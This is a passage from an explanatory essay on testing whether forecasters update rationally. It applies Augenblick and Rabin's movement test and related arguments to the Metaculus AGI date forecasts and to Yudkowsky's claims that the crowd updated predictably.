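If the observer sees both coins at once, the forecast changes once, either up 75 points or down 25, and the average movement is ¼ × 9/16 + ¾ × 1/16, which is again 3/16. The expected total is the same whether the information arrives gradually or all at once. This result depends on squaring the changes, because a rational forecaster's absolute changes can add up to any total if the forecast moves back and forth in enough small steps.

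The excess of movement, (2p − 1)(p − q), is positive when a probability above 50% falls or one below 50% rises. A forecaster therefore has excess movement on average if their probabilities tend to drift back toward 50%, and too little movement if they tend to drift toward certainty.

### What one path can prove

Suppose a single question starts at 50%, so its expected movement is 0.25. Because movement can't be negative, it can exceed 5 at most 5% of the time; otherwise its average would be above 0.25. We can therefore reject rationality at the usual 95% level if movement exceeds 5. Augenblick and Rabin lower this cutoff to 2.69 by bounding the variance of movement, and to about 2.07 with a more complicated proof. Their numerical work suggests that the true cutoff is about 1.31.

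These cutoffs are hard to exceed. A change of 25 percentage points contributes 0.0625, so passing 2.07 takes 34 such changes, or more than 200 changes of ten points. The cutoffs allow for the worst possible process, though. In a simulation where each signal pointed the right way three times in four, only 5% of rational paths had a movement above about 0.65. Later revisions can only add movement, so the upper cutoffs can be used on questions that are still open, such as those about AGI.

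There is no equivalent lower cutoff. Suppose a forecast of AGI before some fixed date climbs from 50% to 90% in 40 monthly steps of one point. Its movement is 40 × 0.01² = 0.004, while its uncertainty falls by 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16, which is 40 times as much. A rational forecaster could produce this path, even though it looks like extremely sluggish updating, if every month there was a small chance of news that would rule out AGI before that date and send the forecast to zero. Each one-point rise would have to be just likely enough to balance that risk, and the chance of completing the whole climb would be 50/90, or about 56%.

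So a rational forecaster is more likely than not to follow this path, and smaller steps would reduce its movement further without making it less likely. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win unless they commit a gaffe, so their chance of winning rises slightly each day they don't. The missing movement is in the paths where the gaffe happens. Someone who sees only one path can't tell whether it could have ended in a collapse.

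A test can detect too little movement across several independent questions, because some of the forecasts should have collapsed. For 200 resolved questions that all start at 50%, total movement should average 50 and lie between 14.6 and 85.4 at least 95% of the time. With 20 questions there is still no lower limit. For practical use, Augenblick and Rabin recommend a less cautious test, which takes the average difference between movement and uncertainty reduction over many revisions and compares that average with its standard error. They advise against using this test unless total movement is at least 3, which takes about a dozen resolved questions starting at 50%.

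### Which errors each test finds

The serial-correlation test multiplies the next revision by the previous one, while the movement test multiplies it by 2p − 1, whose size grows with the distance from 50%. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who made various errors while receiving a long series of signals, each right 75% of the time. The table gives the share of simulations in which each test detected the error from 100 forecast paths. A forecaster who makes no error should trigger a test about 5% of the time.

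| Forecaster's error | Movement test | Serial correlation | Average revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives new evidence 85% of its proper weight | 63% | 14% | 8% |
| Gives new evidence 120% of its proper weight | 62% | 14% | 3% |
| Gives the previous belief 95% of its proper weight | 70% | 24% | 3% |
| Gives the previous belief 120% of its proper weight | 100% | 87% | 10% |
| Starts at 60% when 50% is right | 6% | 6% | 52% |

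The movement test does best on the first four errors, which all concern how people weigh evidence. It is poor at detecting a wrong starting belief, and averaging the revisions works far better for that. This matters for AGI forecasts because critics mainly complain that the revisions have gone one way, and a starting belief that was too sceptical would produce that pattern even if the forecaster updated perfectly afterwards.

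The underreaction in the table also differs from Nordhaus's sluggish updating, in which a forecaster responds to the same news over several revisions. The simulated forecaster undervalues each signal and never corrects for this later, so there are no follow-up revisions for a serial correlation test to detect. Suppose instead that news should move a probability from 50% to 90%, and a sluggish forecaster moves half the remaining distance each time, to 70%, then 80%, then 85%. Serial correlation detects this directly. The movement test can also detect it over enough questions, because the revisions contribute only about 0.053 of movement, while the uncertainty falls by 0.16. Augenblick and Rabin expect serial correlation to be the stronger test for a forecaster who overreacts and then reverses the overreaction at the next revision.

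The movement test does not need regular intervals, which is an advantage for AI forecasts because forecasters of AI timelines often revise whenever they have time. Serial correlation, by contrast, may be quite different over one month than over three. Expected movement still equals expected uncertainty reduction when an outsider sees only some of the revisions.

For the same reason, the test can't detect information that a forecaster ignores completely. Someone who never reads about AI and never changes their probability passes, as does someone who consistently misses one kind of news. The test also can't detect mistakes made at exactly 50%, where 2p − 1 is zero, so a forecaster who always moved from 50% to 75% would pass. But it can detect when someone forgets everything except the latest signal, which calibration checks miss. Events to which that person gives 75% may well happen 75% of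 the time, but their beliefs keep swinging without settling.

Noise in the published figures creates excess movement. If each figure contains independent error with variance σ², that error affects both the revision that produces the figure and the next one, so noise adds 2σ² per revision. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the test to the beliefs of AI agents, includes the same calculation. For a probability that stays near 50%, errors of about five percentage points would add 0.005 per revision. Over 50 revisions they would add 0.25, as much movement as the question should produce from the first forecast to resolution.

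Noise lowers serial correlation instead. *is metaculus slow to update* looked for momentum in about 1,000 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus and found that a rise one day usually preceded a fall the next. Only the questions with the most predictions showed any momentum, with a correlation of perhaps 0.1, which the author read off a chart. Noise probably caused the reversals, since they were strongest where few people had made predictions.

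### Geopolitical forecasters and betting markets

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to 593,218 forecasts that 3,408 volunteers made of 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' probabilities moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Noise is an unlikely explanation, because forecasts near 50% would need a standard error of about 13 points to produce this excess movement. The excess was also fairly stable in individuals. Among those who made more forecasts than average, it had a correlation of 0.71 between the two halves of a year. The organisers paid people for taking part but not for accuracy, so the volunteers may have been less careful than professionals.

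These volunteers' forecasts moved too much, whereas economists' consensus forecasts move too little. The two findings are compatible, since Bordalo and colleagues found that individual economists often overreact even when their average forecast moves too slowly. The findings suggest that one shouldn't assume an individual AI forecaster updates too slowly just because a crowd's forecast has.

Prices on Betfair, a British betting exchange, came much closer to the rational benchmark. Across 286,257 sporting events, movement exceeded uncertainty reduction by 4.6%, and by only 1.2% after Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades. For American football, the excess was still 16%. A computer model's in-game estimates of each baseball team's chance of winning moved about 7% too little. The estimates were based on similar past games, so they could be wrong if baseball had changed since then.

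An average close to the benchmark may hide errors that cancel out. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, argue that people usually know which way news should move their beliefs but are unsure how far. People therefore treat most news as moderately strong evidence, which makes them overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence.

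In one experiment, 500 people saw a card from one of two decks and estimated which deck it had come from. When the decks were nearly identical, so that the card revealed very little, people reacted as if it were twice as informative as it was. They reacted too little when the decks were very different. In a 2023 draft, Augenblick and colleagues estimated that people switch from overreacting to underreacting when the card points to the right deck 64% of the time. Nearly all earlier experiments had used stronger evidence, which may be why psychologists had concluded that people generally underreact.

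In a second experiment, 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning at different points in a game. They overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of the result, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth. Augenblick and colleagues then ran the movement test on about 260,000 sporting events and roughly 20 years of options on the S&P 500 share index. Prices moved too much far from the outcome, when a day's news is usually weak evidence of it. In the last two weeks before an option expired, they moved by the right amount or too little.

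If AI forecasters behave the same way, they overreact to each minor model release and underreact to the rare result that should change their minds. That would fit both Kokotajlo's complaint that the crowd was late and the jumpiness of individual forecasts, but it is an extrapolation from cards, sport and shares. The theory also assumes that people notice the news and know in which direction to revise their forecasts. Forecasters may ignore weak evidence about AI altogether, and they sometimes disagree about whether a result makes AGI look nearer. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, attribute overreaction and underreaction to limits on attention and processing, and their model predicts overreaction in complex environments.

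## When rational revisions mostly go one way

Yudkowsky complained about two sudden falls in Metaculus forecasters' date for "weakly general" AI. Scott Alexander reported the first in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022). The date had drifted around the 2040s for about a year, then dropped to 2033 within a week in April 2022, after news of an image generator (DALL-E 2), a language model (PaLM) and a more efficient way to train such models (Chinchilla). Yudkowsky wrote that none of this had changed his view. The second fall followed Gato in May, and he wrote that people could have reached the same conclusion without waiting for it.

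His argument runs roughly like this:

1. A rational forecaster can't predict their own next revision.
2. The Metaculus date kept moving earlier, as an attentive person could have predicted.
3. So the forecasters were slow to use what they already knew.
4. Yudkowsky had reached the same view years before, so he was the better forecaster.

"Predicting" a revision can mean predicting its average value or only its likely direction. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, worries that readers will miss this distinction when a prominent pessimist says that sane people don't update predictably, but adds that the pessimist definitely knows about it.

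The claim that the date "kept moving earlier" was also doubtful in April 2022. Alexander pointed out that the date had been 2033 in 2020 and had then drifted later, so the drop only returned it to its 2020 value.

### Was Yudkowsky ahead?

Jotto999 criticized Yudkowsky's claim to have been ahead, comparing him to a financial pundit who always warns of a recession, never gives a date, and takes credit whenever share prices fall. To earn a reputation as a forecaster, people have to publish their forecasts in advance, with probabilities, and in words clear enough that everyone will agree on whether the event happened. They also need enough forecasts to rule out luck.

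Yudkowsky answered in the comments that his April remark had implied a forecast that the date would move again within three years. It moved again in May, and he called this "a successful advance prediction, if something of a meta one". Eli Tyre replied that if the date had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said he had only been asking a question.

The commenter artifex thought the prediction was too easy to deserve credit. Artifex gave an 80% chance that the date would become five years earlier at some point in the next three years, and an 85% chance that it would become five years later at some point. Both happened. The date was June 2036 at one point in July 2022, July 2043 in September, and March 2038 later. A forecast this volatile passes through many values, so correctly predicting that it will fall at some point doesn't show that its average change was predictable.

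Yudkowsky's defenders made some better points. Zack M. Davis took the remark about being six years ahead to refer to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. On this reading, AlphaGo convinced Yudkowsky that current methods worked, while the Metaculus crowd wasn't convinced until it saw the systems of 2022. Davis still found it infuriating that Yudkowsky sneered without a track record of his own. Adam Shimi argued that Yudkowsky thinks the evidence is too thin to name a year but has long been strong enough to justify worry. If so, he can refuse to give a date while accusing others of being slow, without contradicting himself. Jotto999 replied that people who are very uncertain can publish a very wide range of dates.

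Rob Bensinger found a little advance evidence. Yudkowsky had written the previous December that his own behaviour seemed to imply a median well before 2050, and a Metaculus date had since moved from 2052 to 2035. Bensinger thought this justified only a small change of opinion, which seems right because the forecast was so vague.

The wider argument produced one proper bet. Yudkowsky put 16% on an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano put 8% on it. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's by two to one, the same ratio by which a single toss landing heads favours a two-headed coin over a fair one.

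A crowd moving towards your position is weaker evidence of your skill than it seems. In *Rational predictions often update predictably*, Lewis (2023) imagines a well-calibrated crowd that gives each of ten events a 90% chance, so nine of them happen. An overconfident person gives each event 99%. On nine of the ten questions, the crowd's forecast rises towards this person's, and they seem to have been ahead. But their Brier score, a measure of squared error on which lower is better, is 0.196, while the crowd's is 0.180. The one miss raises their score relative to the crowd's by more than the nine successes lower it.

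People with unusual views should also expect others to move toward those views on average, whether or not the views are right. *Information Validates the Prior* (2020) shows roughly that if two people start with different beliefs, each expects better evidence to bring the other's estimate, on average, closer to their own starting view. For example, suppose Ann gives AGI before 2040 an 80% chance, Bob gives it 20%, and both will eventually learn the answer. Ann thinks Bob will end up at 100% with probability 80% and at 0% otherwise, so she expects his final estimate to average 80%, while Bob expects hers to average 20%.

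The crowd's date may have fallen partly because of Yudkowsky's own influence. Many of the people who forecast AI on Metaculus read LessWrong, where he had announced in early April that he expected AI to arrive relatively soon and probably kill everyone. Alexander wondered whether the resulting panic had moved the forecast, but didn't know.

### Closing windows

Alexander had noticed the same puzzle in a different Metaculus forecast a month before the argument about AGI. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022) describes how the forecast chance of Kyiv falling to Russia before April dropped from 69% to 14% in two weeks, falling almost every day. Traders would soon end such a pattern in a share price.

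Alexander wondered whether old forecasts were lingering in the Metaculus average, but prices on the prediction market Polymarket showed the same decline. It seemed unlikely that Ukraine had been lucky twenty days in a row. Perhaps forecasters were too stubborn, or Ukrainian propaganda was swaying them a little more each day. A reader then suggested a simpler explanation. The chance that a radioactive atom will decay before a given date also falls steadily until the atom decays, if it does, and then jumps to 100%.

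Lewis turned this into a general reply to Yudkowsky, arguing that small, frequent falls can balance rare, large rises. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) states the underlying result that if a set of possible later beliefs averages out to the present belief, some kind of evidence would produce exactly that set.

A commenter on *is metaculus slow to update* gave a clear example. Someone rolls a ten-sided die once a day for ten days, and the question is whether a zero will come up. At the start the probability is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. As long as no zero appears, the correct forecast on each following day is

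61%, 57%, 52%, 47%, 41%, 34%, 27%, 19%, 10% and finally 0%.

The forecast falls every day, and by more each time. Yet the average change is always zero. On the first day there is a 90% chance of losing 3.9 percentage points and a 10% chance of a zero, which adds 34.9 points:

0.9 × (−3.9) + 0.1 × 34.9 ≈ 0.

On the last day, the forecast has a 90% chance of falling from 10% to 0% and a 10% chance of rising to 100%, so the expected change is again zero. Someone who started at 0% to avoid the predictable falls would be wrong about two times in three.

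"Will this happen by that date?" questions are common on forecasting sites, and they all have this kind of closing window. But the window explains only part of the fall in the Kyiv forecast. If the daily risk had been constant, two quiet weeks would have lowered the forecast from 69% to about 48%, not 14%.

Each day that the city held out also made it look more likely to hold out longer, as *ukraine 4 prediction market movement modeling* points out, so the forecast should have fallen faster than the time remaining did. Suppose forecasters were at first 75% sure that Russia was strong, and thought a strong Russia had a 92% chance of taking Kyiv before April and a weak Russia had none. That gives the original forecast of 69%. After two weeks without the city falling, they should be only 50% sure that Russia is strong, and their forecast should be 38%. Other news or forecasters' errors must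 account for the rest of the drop.

### Favourites and long tails

A forecast can be more likely to move one way than the other even if no deadline is approaching. In January 2022 Metaculus gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election as president of France. A forecaster who agrees thinks the evidence so far favours Macron, and so will usually expect the next piece of evidence to favour him too. Lewis supposes that good news for Macron would raise the forecast to 63% and bad news would lower it to 54%. Bad news would move the forecast twice as far as good news, so good news must be twice as likely.

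The forecast already includes the expected good news, but only as something likely. When the news arrives, the remaining doubt about it disappears and the forecast rises a little. If this keeps happening, the record is a long series of small rises, and the next rise becomes still more likely.

Lewis presents this as what to expect when all else is equal, and Carlsmith describes an exception, which came from Katja Grace. You are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. After a mile, you will see a sign if there is no waterfall. There is an 80% chance that you will see no sign, and your chance of dying will then rise to 10%, although you will still expect to live. Carlsmith thinks worry about AI may follow this pattern. Someone who thinks AGI is likely by 2070,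 and that it has a small chance of killing everyone, may become more worried as AGI approaches and relax only once it proves safe.

Even share prices can be more likely to rise than fall. Another commenter on *is metaculus slow to update* imagines a company whose shares trade at $100 until a buyer offers $200 a share. The price jumps only to $170 because the deal might still fail, then rises gradually towards $200 as the closing date approaches. If we ignore interest and assume that the price would return to $100 if the deal failed, $170 implies a 70% chance of success. An investor who buys at $170 has a 70% chance of gaining $30 and a 30% chance of losing $70, so the expected profit is zero.

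Rational revisions also mostly go one way when the quantity being estimated has a long tail. Most start-ups end up worthless and a few become enormously valuable, so the expected value of a new one is far above its most likely value. Lewis would expect the estimate to fall in most cases, as the company heads toward failure, and to rise sharply in the rare case that it succeeds.

### Applying this to AGI dates

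Lewis includes waiting times among the quantities that often have long tails. If the yearly chance of AGI is constant, the expected AGI date usually drifts later, unlike the expected value of a start-up, which is also long-tailed but usually sinks.

Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2026 thinks AGI, under some fixed definition, has a 5% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't already arrived. The average wait is 20 years, so the mean date is 2046. The median date is 2040. If 2027 passes without AGI, the forecaster faces the same wait as before, starting a year later, so the mean becomes 2047 and the median 2041. If AGI arrives in 2027, the mean falls by 19 years. The average change in the mean is

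0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 19 = 0.

The forecaster will almost always revise their date to a later one. Their probability of AGI by the end of 2040 will usually fall, from 51% to 49% in the first year, like the forecasts for the die.

The passing of time can't explain why AGI dates have moved earlier. Whatever probability a forecaster gives each year, a year without AGI rules out that year and leaves the later ones, which can only push the median later. A forecaster whose median stays at 2040 throughout 2027 must have seen something that made AGI look closer.

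A forecast with a long tail of late dates can keep moving earlier if the rare event is an obstacle. One reader of Carlsmith imagined someone who expects AI progress to stall below AGI. Each year that it doesn't stall, this person has to become more confident that AGI is coming.

For a small example, suppose AGI will arrive in 2036 unless research hits a wall, in which case it will arrive in 2086. At the end of 2026, a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance of hitting the wall in each of the next five years, and no chance after that. The total chance of a wall is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, so the mean date is about 2056. If 2027 passes without a wall, the mean moves 3.3 years earlier. If the wall appears, the mean moves 29.5 years later, to 2086:

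0.9 × (−3.3) + 0.1 × 29.5 ≈ 0.

There is a 59% chance that the wall never appears. In that case the forecaster's yearly dates are 2056, 2053, 2050, 2046, 2041 and 2036. The forecaster has made no mistake, yet all five revisions move the date earlier, by 20 years in total.

Medians can drift in the same way. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 2032 and 2052 if there is no wall, and arrives after 2052 if there is one. Then the median starts at about 2049 and ends at 2042 if the wall never appears.

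The forecasters in both examples have a long tail of late dates, but their dates usually move in opposite directions because a different surprise is rare in each. If the rare surprise is the arrival of AGI, dates usually move later, and if it is an obstacle to progress, they usually move earlier. The Metaculus forecasters could therefore defend moving their dates earlier by saying that they had been worried about an obstacle. An outsider can see from the published range how much weight they gave to late dates, but not how much of it came from that worry or whether the worry was reasonable.

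### Open questions and known endings

People who check old forecasts can create a trend by choosing which ones to look at. Suppose 100 separate questions each ask whether a ten-sided die, rolled once a day, will show a zero within ten days. Each forecast starts at 65%. After five days, about 41 of the dice have shown a zero, and those forecasts have jumped to 100%. The other 59 questions are still open, and their forecasts have all fallen by 24 points. Anyone who examines only the open questions will wrongly conclude that the forecasters started too high every time. To avoid this error, the sample has to include the resolved questions and their final jump.

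Leaving out resolved questions would hide a fall in forecast AGI dates, so it can't explain why the dates keep falling. A sample of open questions excludes the possible histories in which AGI has already arrived and the forecast date has moved earlier, to the present. Without those histories, the remaining dates should appear to drift later.

People also notice charts that look odd. The Kyiv and AGI forecasts became famous because they moved so far in one direction, whereas daily rises on Metaculus tend to reverse.

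Knowing how a question ended is also misleading because it makes forecasters look slow to revise. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* listed the crowd's earlier forecasts of an invasion: 35% in mid-December, 52% in mid-January, then 65%, 75% and 89% during February. Now that we know Russia invaded, it looks as if the forecasters could have reached 89% much sooner.

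A rational forecaster expects no change, on average, in their probability of an event. Hart and Rinott (2020) prove in *Posterior Probabilities* that someone who knows the event will happen should nevertheless expect the forecaster's probability to rise. The forecaster has to allow for the possibility that the event won't happen, in which case evidence for it would be less common.

Suppose a forecaster starts at 50% and receives signals that are each right three times in four. The first signal will move the forecast to 75% or 25%, which look equally likely to the forecaster. But if the event is going to happen, the forecast will move to 75% three times in four, so it will average 62.5%. The average rises to 70% after two signals and 76% after three. So if we collect only events that happened, even perfect forecasters' probabilities will rise steadily on average. Their probabilities for events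 that didn't happen will fall to match, and the average over both groups will stay at 50%.

Hart and Rinott warn that someone who knows more than the outcome may expect forecasts to move away from the truth. Suppose we know that AGI will arrive in December 2040. A forecaster who assumes a constant yearly chance of AGI will grow steadily less confident of "AGI by the end of 2040" until AGI arrives. A reader of Carlsmith makes the same point with a waterfall at the end of a river, where every quiet mile makes the passengers more confident of something false.

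Nobody knows yet when AGI will arrive, and it's easy to mistake the latest forecast for the answer. If the forecast has moved from 2050 to 2030, the revisions must add up to minus 20 years, so they will look one-sided when judged against the 2030 forecast, however reasonable each one was at the time.

### When the average is predictable

None of this excuses a forecaster whose average revision is predictable. Carlsmith gives an example involving GPT-6, which was then a future model. Someone is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". They say that this would put their probability of an AI catastrophe at 20%, and that otherwise it would be 10%, so today they say 18%. But when they actually meet a scary-smart GPT-6, they feel a fear they had never managed to imagine, and say 50%. Their average later forecast is

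0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

If they could have foreseen this reaction, and think it would be reasonable, they should have said 42% from the start.

Carlsmith suspects he made this mistake himself. In 2021 he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. Together these numbers implied that, if he saw such AI built, he would be 92% sure of avoiding catastrophe. He soon realised that he expected to be much more frightened than that, and he more than doubled his 5% estimate.

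A predictable average change shows that one of the forecasts is wrong, but it may be the later one. Carlsmith mentions people with a fear of flying who know they will think a crash much more likely once they board. They should keep the estimate they made on the ground. Similarly, if the Metaculus date predictably moves earlier after every impressive demonstration, the crowd's forecasts beforehand may be too late, or the crowd may be overreacting to the demonstrations.

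The philosopher Kevin Dorst denies that either forecast has to be wrong. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* disputes this and describes his example of a student who is 50% sure that guns increase safety and is about to attend a liberal college. The student expects to become more liberal there, as students at such colleges tend to. Dorst thinks the student can rationally hold the present belief while expecting that shift. But if the student thinks the college will teach them something true about guns, it is hard to see why they should wait to change their mind. If they think it will only surround them with liberals, they have no reason to trust the opinion they will leave with.

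Anyone who accuses a forecaster of updating predictably therefore has to say how likely and how large the revisions in each direction would be. Suppose Metaculus forecasters put the chance of AGI before 2040 at 50%, and a critic is 80% sure that the figure will be 55% in a year's time. If the critic thinks it will otherwise fall to 30%, the average is 50%, which matches the current forecast, so the critic has no grounds for the accusation. If the critic thinks it will otherwise fall only to 45%, the average is 53%, and either the forecasters or the critic has misjudged the evidence to come. In his 2022 remarks about Metaculus, Yudkowsky gave only the direction.

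## The Metaculus dates for AGI

Metaculus has two long-running questions about when AGI will arrive, and people often quote the answer to one as if it belonged to the other. Anthony opened the weak question, which asks about "weakly general AI", on 18 January 2020. The strict question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), opened on 23 August of that year and sets a harder test.

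### What would count

*Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* reproduces an older wording of both. To settle the weak question, a single system must be able to:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges exchange text messages with a program and a person and try to tell which is which;
- score at least 90% on a version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what a pronoun refers to in tricky sentences;
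- match the 75th percentile of students on the maths section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and having seen fewer than ten such exams in training;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

The strict question replaces the chat with a two-hour test by judges trying to identify the machine. The system must also assemble a 1:8 scale model Ferrari from written instructions, average 90% on a large set of exam questions from many subjects, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

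Neither list quite matches what people mean by AGI. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* calls the strict definition too demanding because it includes robotics, which lags behind the rest of AI. The strict date may therefore partly be a forecast of progress in robotics. The review also calls the definition too lax, because a system could meet it without being able to do most remote jobs or have new scientific insights.

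The weak date has come to depend heavily on a video game. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the AI commentator Ethan Mollick wrote in February 2026 that OpenAI's models had met three of the four conditions, all but the Atari game. But Mollick credited a different model with each of the three, and the question requires one system to meet them all. A trader in the play-money market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* had bet against it because of the game and the single-system requirement. David Johnston raised a similar doubt in 2022, that nobody would bother to build such a combination. Because of these two requirements, AI could improve a great deal without the weak date changing.

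People can also disagree about whether a system has passed. Under the rule that Our World in Data (2023) reproduces, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses would settle a dispute by majority vote. The official date would be the day someone first publicly described the winning system, which might be well before the vote. So a forecaster can reasonably put some probability on a date in the past.

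### The record since 2020

The table gives the median date at each reading, with the 25th and 75th percentile dates in brackets where they are known. "By" means the reading was taken no later than the month shown, but the exact day is unknown.

| When | Weak question | Strict question | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2050 | about 2070 | The Decoder; 80,000 Hours |
| Early 2022 | Oct 2042 | mid-2057 | The Decoder |
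| Mid-April 2022 | 2033 | – | Astral Codex Ten |
| Spring or summer 2023 | Jan 2026 | Oct 2031 | The Decoder |
| By Dec 2024 | Dec 2026 (Sep 2025 – Oct 2029) | – | Metaculus |
| By Feb 2025 | – | Apr 2030 (Oct 2026 – Apr 2038) | Metaculus |
| By July 2025 | May 2027 (Dec 2025 – May 2030) | – | Metaculus |
| By Aug 2025 | Apr 2027 (Jan 2026 – June 2030) | July 2032 (Nov 2027 – Dec 2041) | Metaculus; Metaculus |
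| Late Oct 2025 | Oct 2027 | June 2033 (Oct 2028 – June 2045) | Anthony |
| 26 Feb 2026 | – | Apr 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
| 15 Mar 2026 | – | Sep 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| Spring 2026 | June 2028 (Nov 2026 – Mar 2032) | Feb 2033 (Mar 2029 – June 2041) | Metaculus |
| July–Oct 2026 | Sep 2027 (Sep 2026 – Nov 2029) | Nov 2030 (Mar 2028 – Oct 2036) | Metaculus |

Most of the fall in both dates came in little more than a year, between early 2022 and the spring or summer of 2023, when the weak date moved about 17 years earlier and the strict date about 26. Before that, the weak date had risen from 2033, where it stood at one point in 2020.

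After 2023 the weak date moved gradually from January 2026 to June 2028, staying roughly two years away for much of that time. The strict date reached April 2030 around the start of 2025, moved to June 2033 by October, and stayed near there until the spring. Then both dates moved earlier again, the strict one by more than two years. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* also shows the Metaculus crowd and several well-known forecasters moving to later dates between 2025 and 2026.

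The chart is often drawn to show years remaining until AGI instead of the forecast date, which makes the fall look steeper. 80,000 Hours describes it as a drop from 50 years away to five in about four years. About four years of that 45-year drop would have happened even if nobody had revised their forecast, because time passed.

### Tests by hand

Each question has ten medians and therefore nine revisions. On the weak question, five revisions moved the date earlier and four moved it later. On the strict question, the split was six to three. A fair coin lands heads at least six times in nine tosses about a quarter of the time, so the directions alone are unremarkable, even if a rational median should move earlier and later equally often.

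The correlation between each revision and the one before it is about 0.7 for the weak question and 0.4 for the strict one. These positive correlations resemble the sluggishness Nordhaus found in economic forecasts, but they come entirely from the big fall. If the series start with the 2023 medians, both correlations are about −0.3. Each of the four estimates uses five to eight pairs of revisions and has a standard error of roughly 0.4, so all four are weak evidence about whether successive revisions are correlated.

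The readings are also unevenly spaced. Two of the strict readings are 17 days apart and others are more than a year apart, which makes any serial correlation hard to interpret. Metaculus keeps the full history of each question, so someone with the daily figures could test revisions over equal intervals. They would still be testing medians, which a rational forecaster can revise in a predictable direction.

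Threshold probabilities avoid that problem, and the published ranges allow a rough version from late 2024 onwards. Following Foster and Stine, one can fix the threshold at the first median that comes with a range. For the weak question this is 11 December 2026, and for the strict question it is 4 April 2030. In every later reading with a range, the threshold lies between the lower quartile and the median, so the probability must be between 25% and 50%. Drawing a straight line between those two points gives the following estimates:

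| When | Weak AGI before 11 Dec 2026 | Strict AGI before 4 Apr 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| First reading | 50% | 50% |
| By July 2025 | 43% | – |
| By Aug 2025 | 43% | 38% |
| Late Oct 2025 | – | 33% |
| Spring 2026 | 26% | 32% |
| July–Oct 2026 | 31% | 44% |

For the weak question, movement was about 0.036 and uncertainty reduction about 0.037, nearly equal, as expected of a rational forecaster. For the strict question, movement was about 0.033 but uncertainty reduction was only 0.003, because the probability fell and then recovered most of the loss. A gap like that would indicate excess movement if it appeared across many questions. But Augenblick and Rabin recommend total movement of at least 3 for their standard test, and these two questions total about 0.07. They also aren't independent, since the same news affects both.

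These probabilities fell up to spring 2026, but they could have fallen without any disappointing news about AI, because the deadline was getting closer and AGI hadn't arrived. We can estimate how much of the change in the dates came from the passage of time alone by taking an old forecast and removing the dates that have already passed.

For the weak question, the forecast from late 2024 put roughly 38% on dates before May 2026. If weak AGI had not arrived by then, the new median would be the date that splits the remaining 62% in half. The old forecast reached that point, 38 + 31 = 69%, around the beginning of 2029. The actual median in spring 2026 was June 2028. Forecasters had moved their median a year and a half later, but that was less than the passing of time alone would justify, so on balance the other news must have made weak AGI look closer.

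The same calculation for the strict question is rougher, because it depends on how the earliest quarter of the forecast's probability was distributed. Starting from the early 2025 forecast, it gives a median of 2032 or 2033 for spring 2026, and the actual median was February 2033. The passing of time could account for most or all of the rise, but it can't explain why the median had already reached June 2033 by October 2025, after only a few months. Forecasters probably did shift toward later dates in the middle of 2025 and then change their minds.

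None of this can be done for the drop in the forecast dates during 2022 and 2023, which is the part people argue about, because only medians are available for that period. The medians imply that the probability of strict AGI before October 2031 rose to 50% from a lower value in early 2022. Even if it started at only 10%, a rational forecaster's probability could rise to 50% as often as one time in five. The drop in the weak question's date was mostly the same event, so the two questions provide only one such rise.

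### AGI by Halloween 2023

If the revisions were predictable, extending the trend in past forecasts should have predicted later ones. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) reported on 24 March 2023 that the weak date was a little over two years away and the strict date about ten. One reader plotted the past forecasts for the strict question against the dates they were made and fitted a straight line.

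The line fell by 5.5 forecast years per calendar year and, when extended until the forecast date met the current date, put AGI on 9 October 2025. An earlier download of the data had given a fall of 6.5 years per year and an arrival in June. When the reader used only the forecasts from 2022 onwards, the line fell by 16 years per year and put AGI on 31 October 2023.

AGI did not arrive on 31 October 2023, the earlier of the two predicted dates. In late October 2025, a few weeks after the later one, the strict median was June 2033. That was about where it had been when Leong wrote, as a forecast of no change would have predicted. The gentler line had implied a fall of some 14 years over that period.

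Some readers of Leong's post already saw why the extrapolated lines were unreliable. One noticed that the date had drifted later throughout 2021 and then reversed, so the slope depended on the starting point. Another saw a single steep drop in early 2022 and an almost flat line since, a reading that proved far more accurate than either extrapolation.

This counts against anyone who would have predicted another large fall, but it is a weak test of whether the crowd was slow to update. The median date on an open question can hardly go below the present, so the revisions had to shrink however slowly the forecasters were learning. At the speed of the earlier fall, a date ten years away would reach the present in about 18 months. The partial adjustment model runs into the same limit. With λ at 0.4, as in economists' consensus forecasts, a 26-year cut should be followed by another of about ten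 years, which would have moved the strict date from 2031 to 2021.

### Momentum from day to day

Daily figures from other Metaculus questions better show how the crowd revises its forecasts. In the analysis of about 1,000 yes-or-no questions, daily changes mostly reversed, though there was a hint of momentum on the most popular questions.

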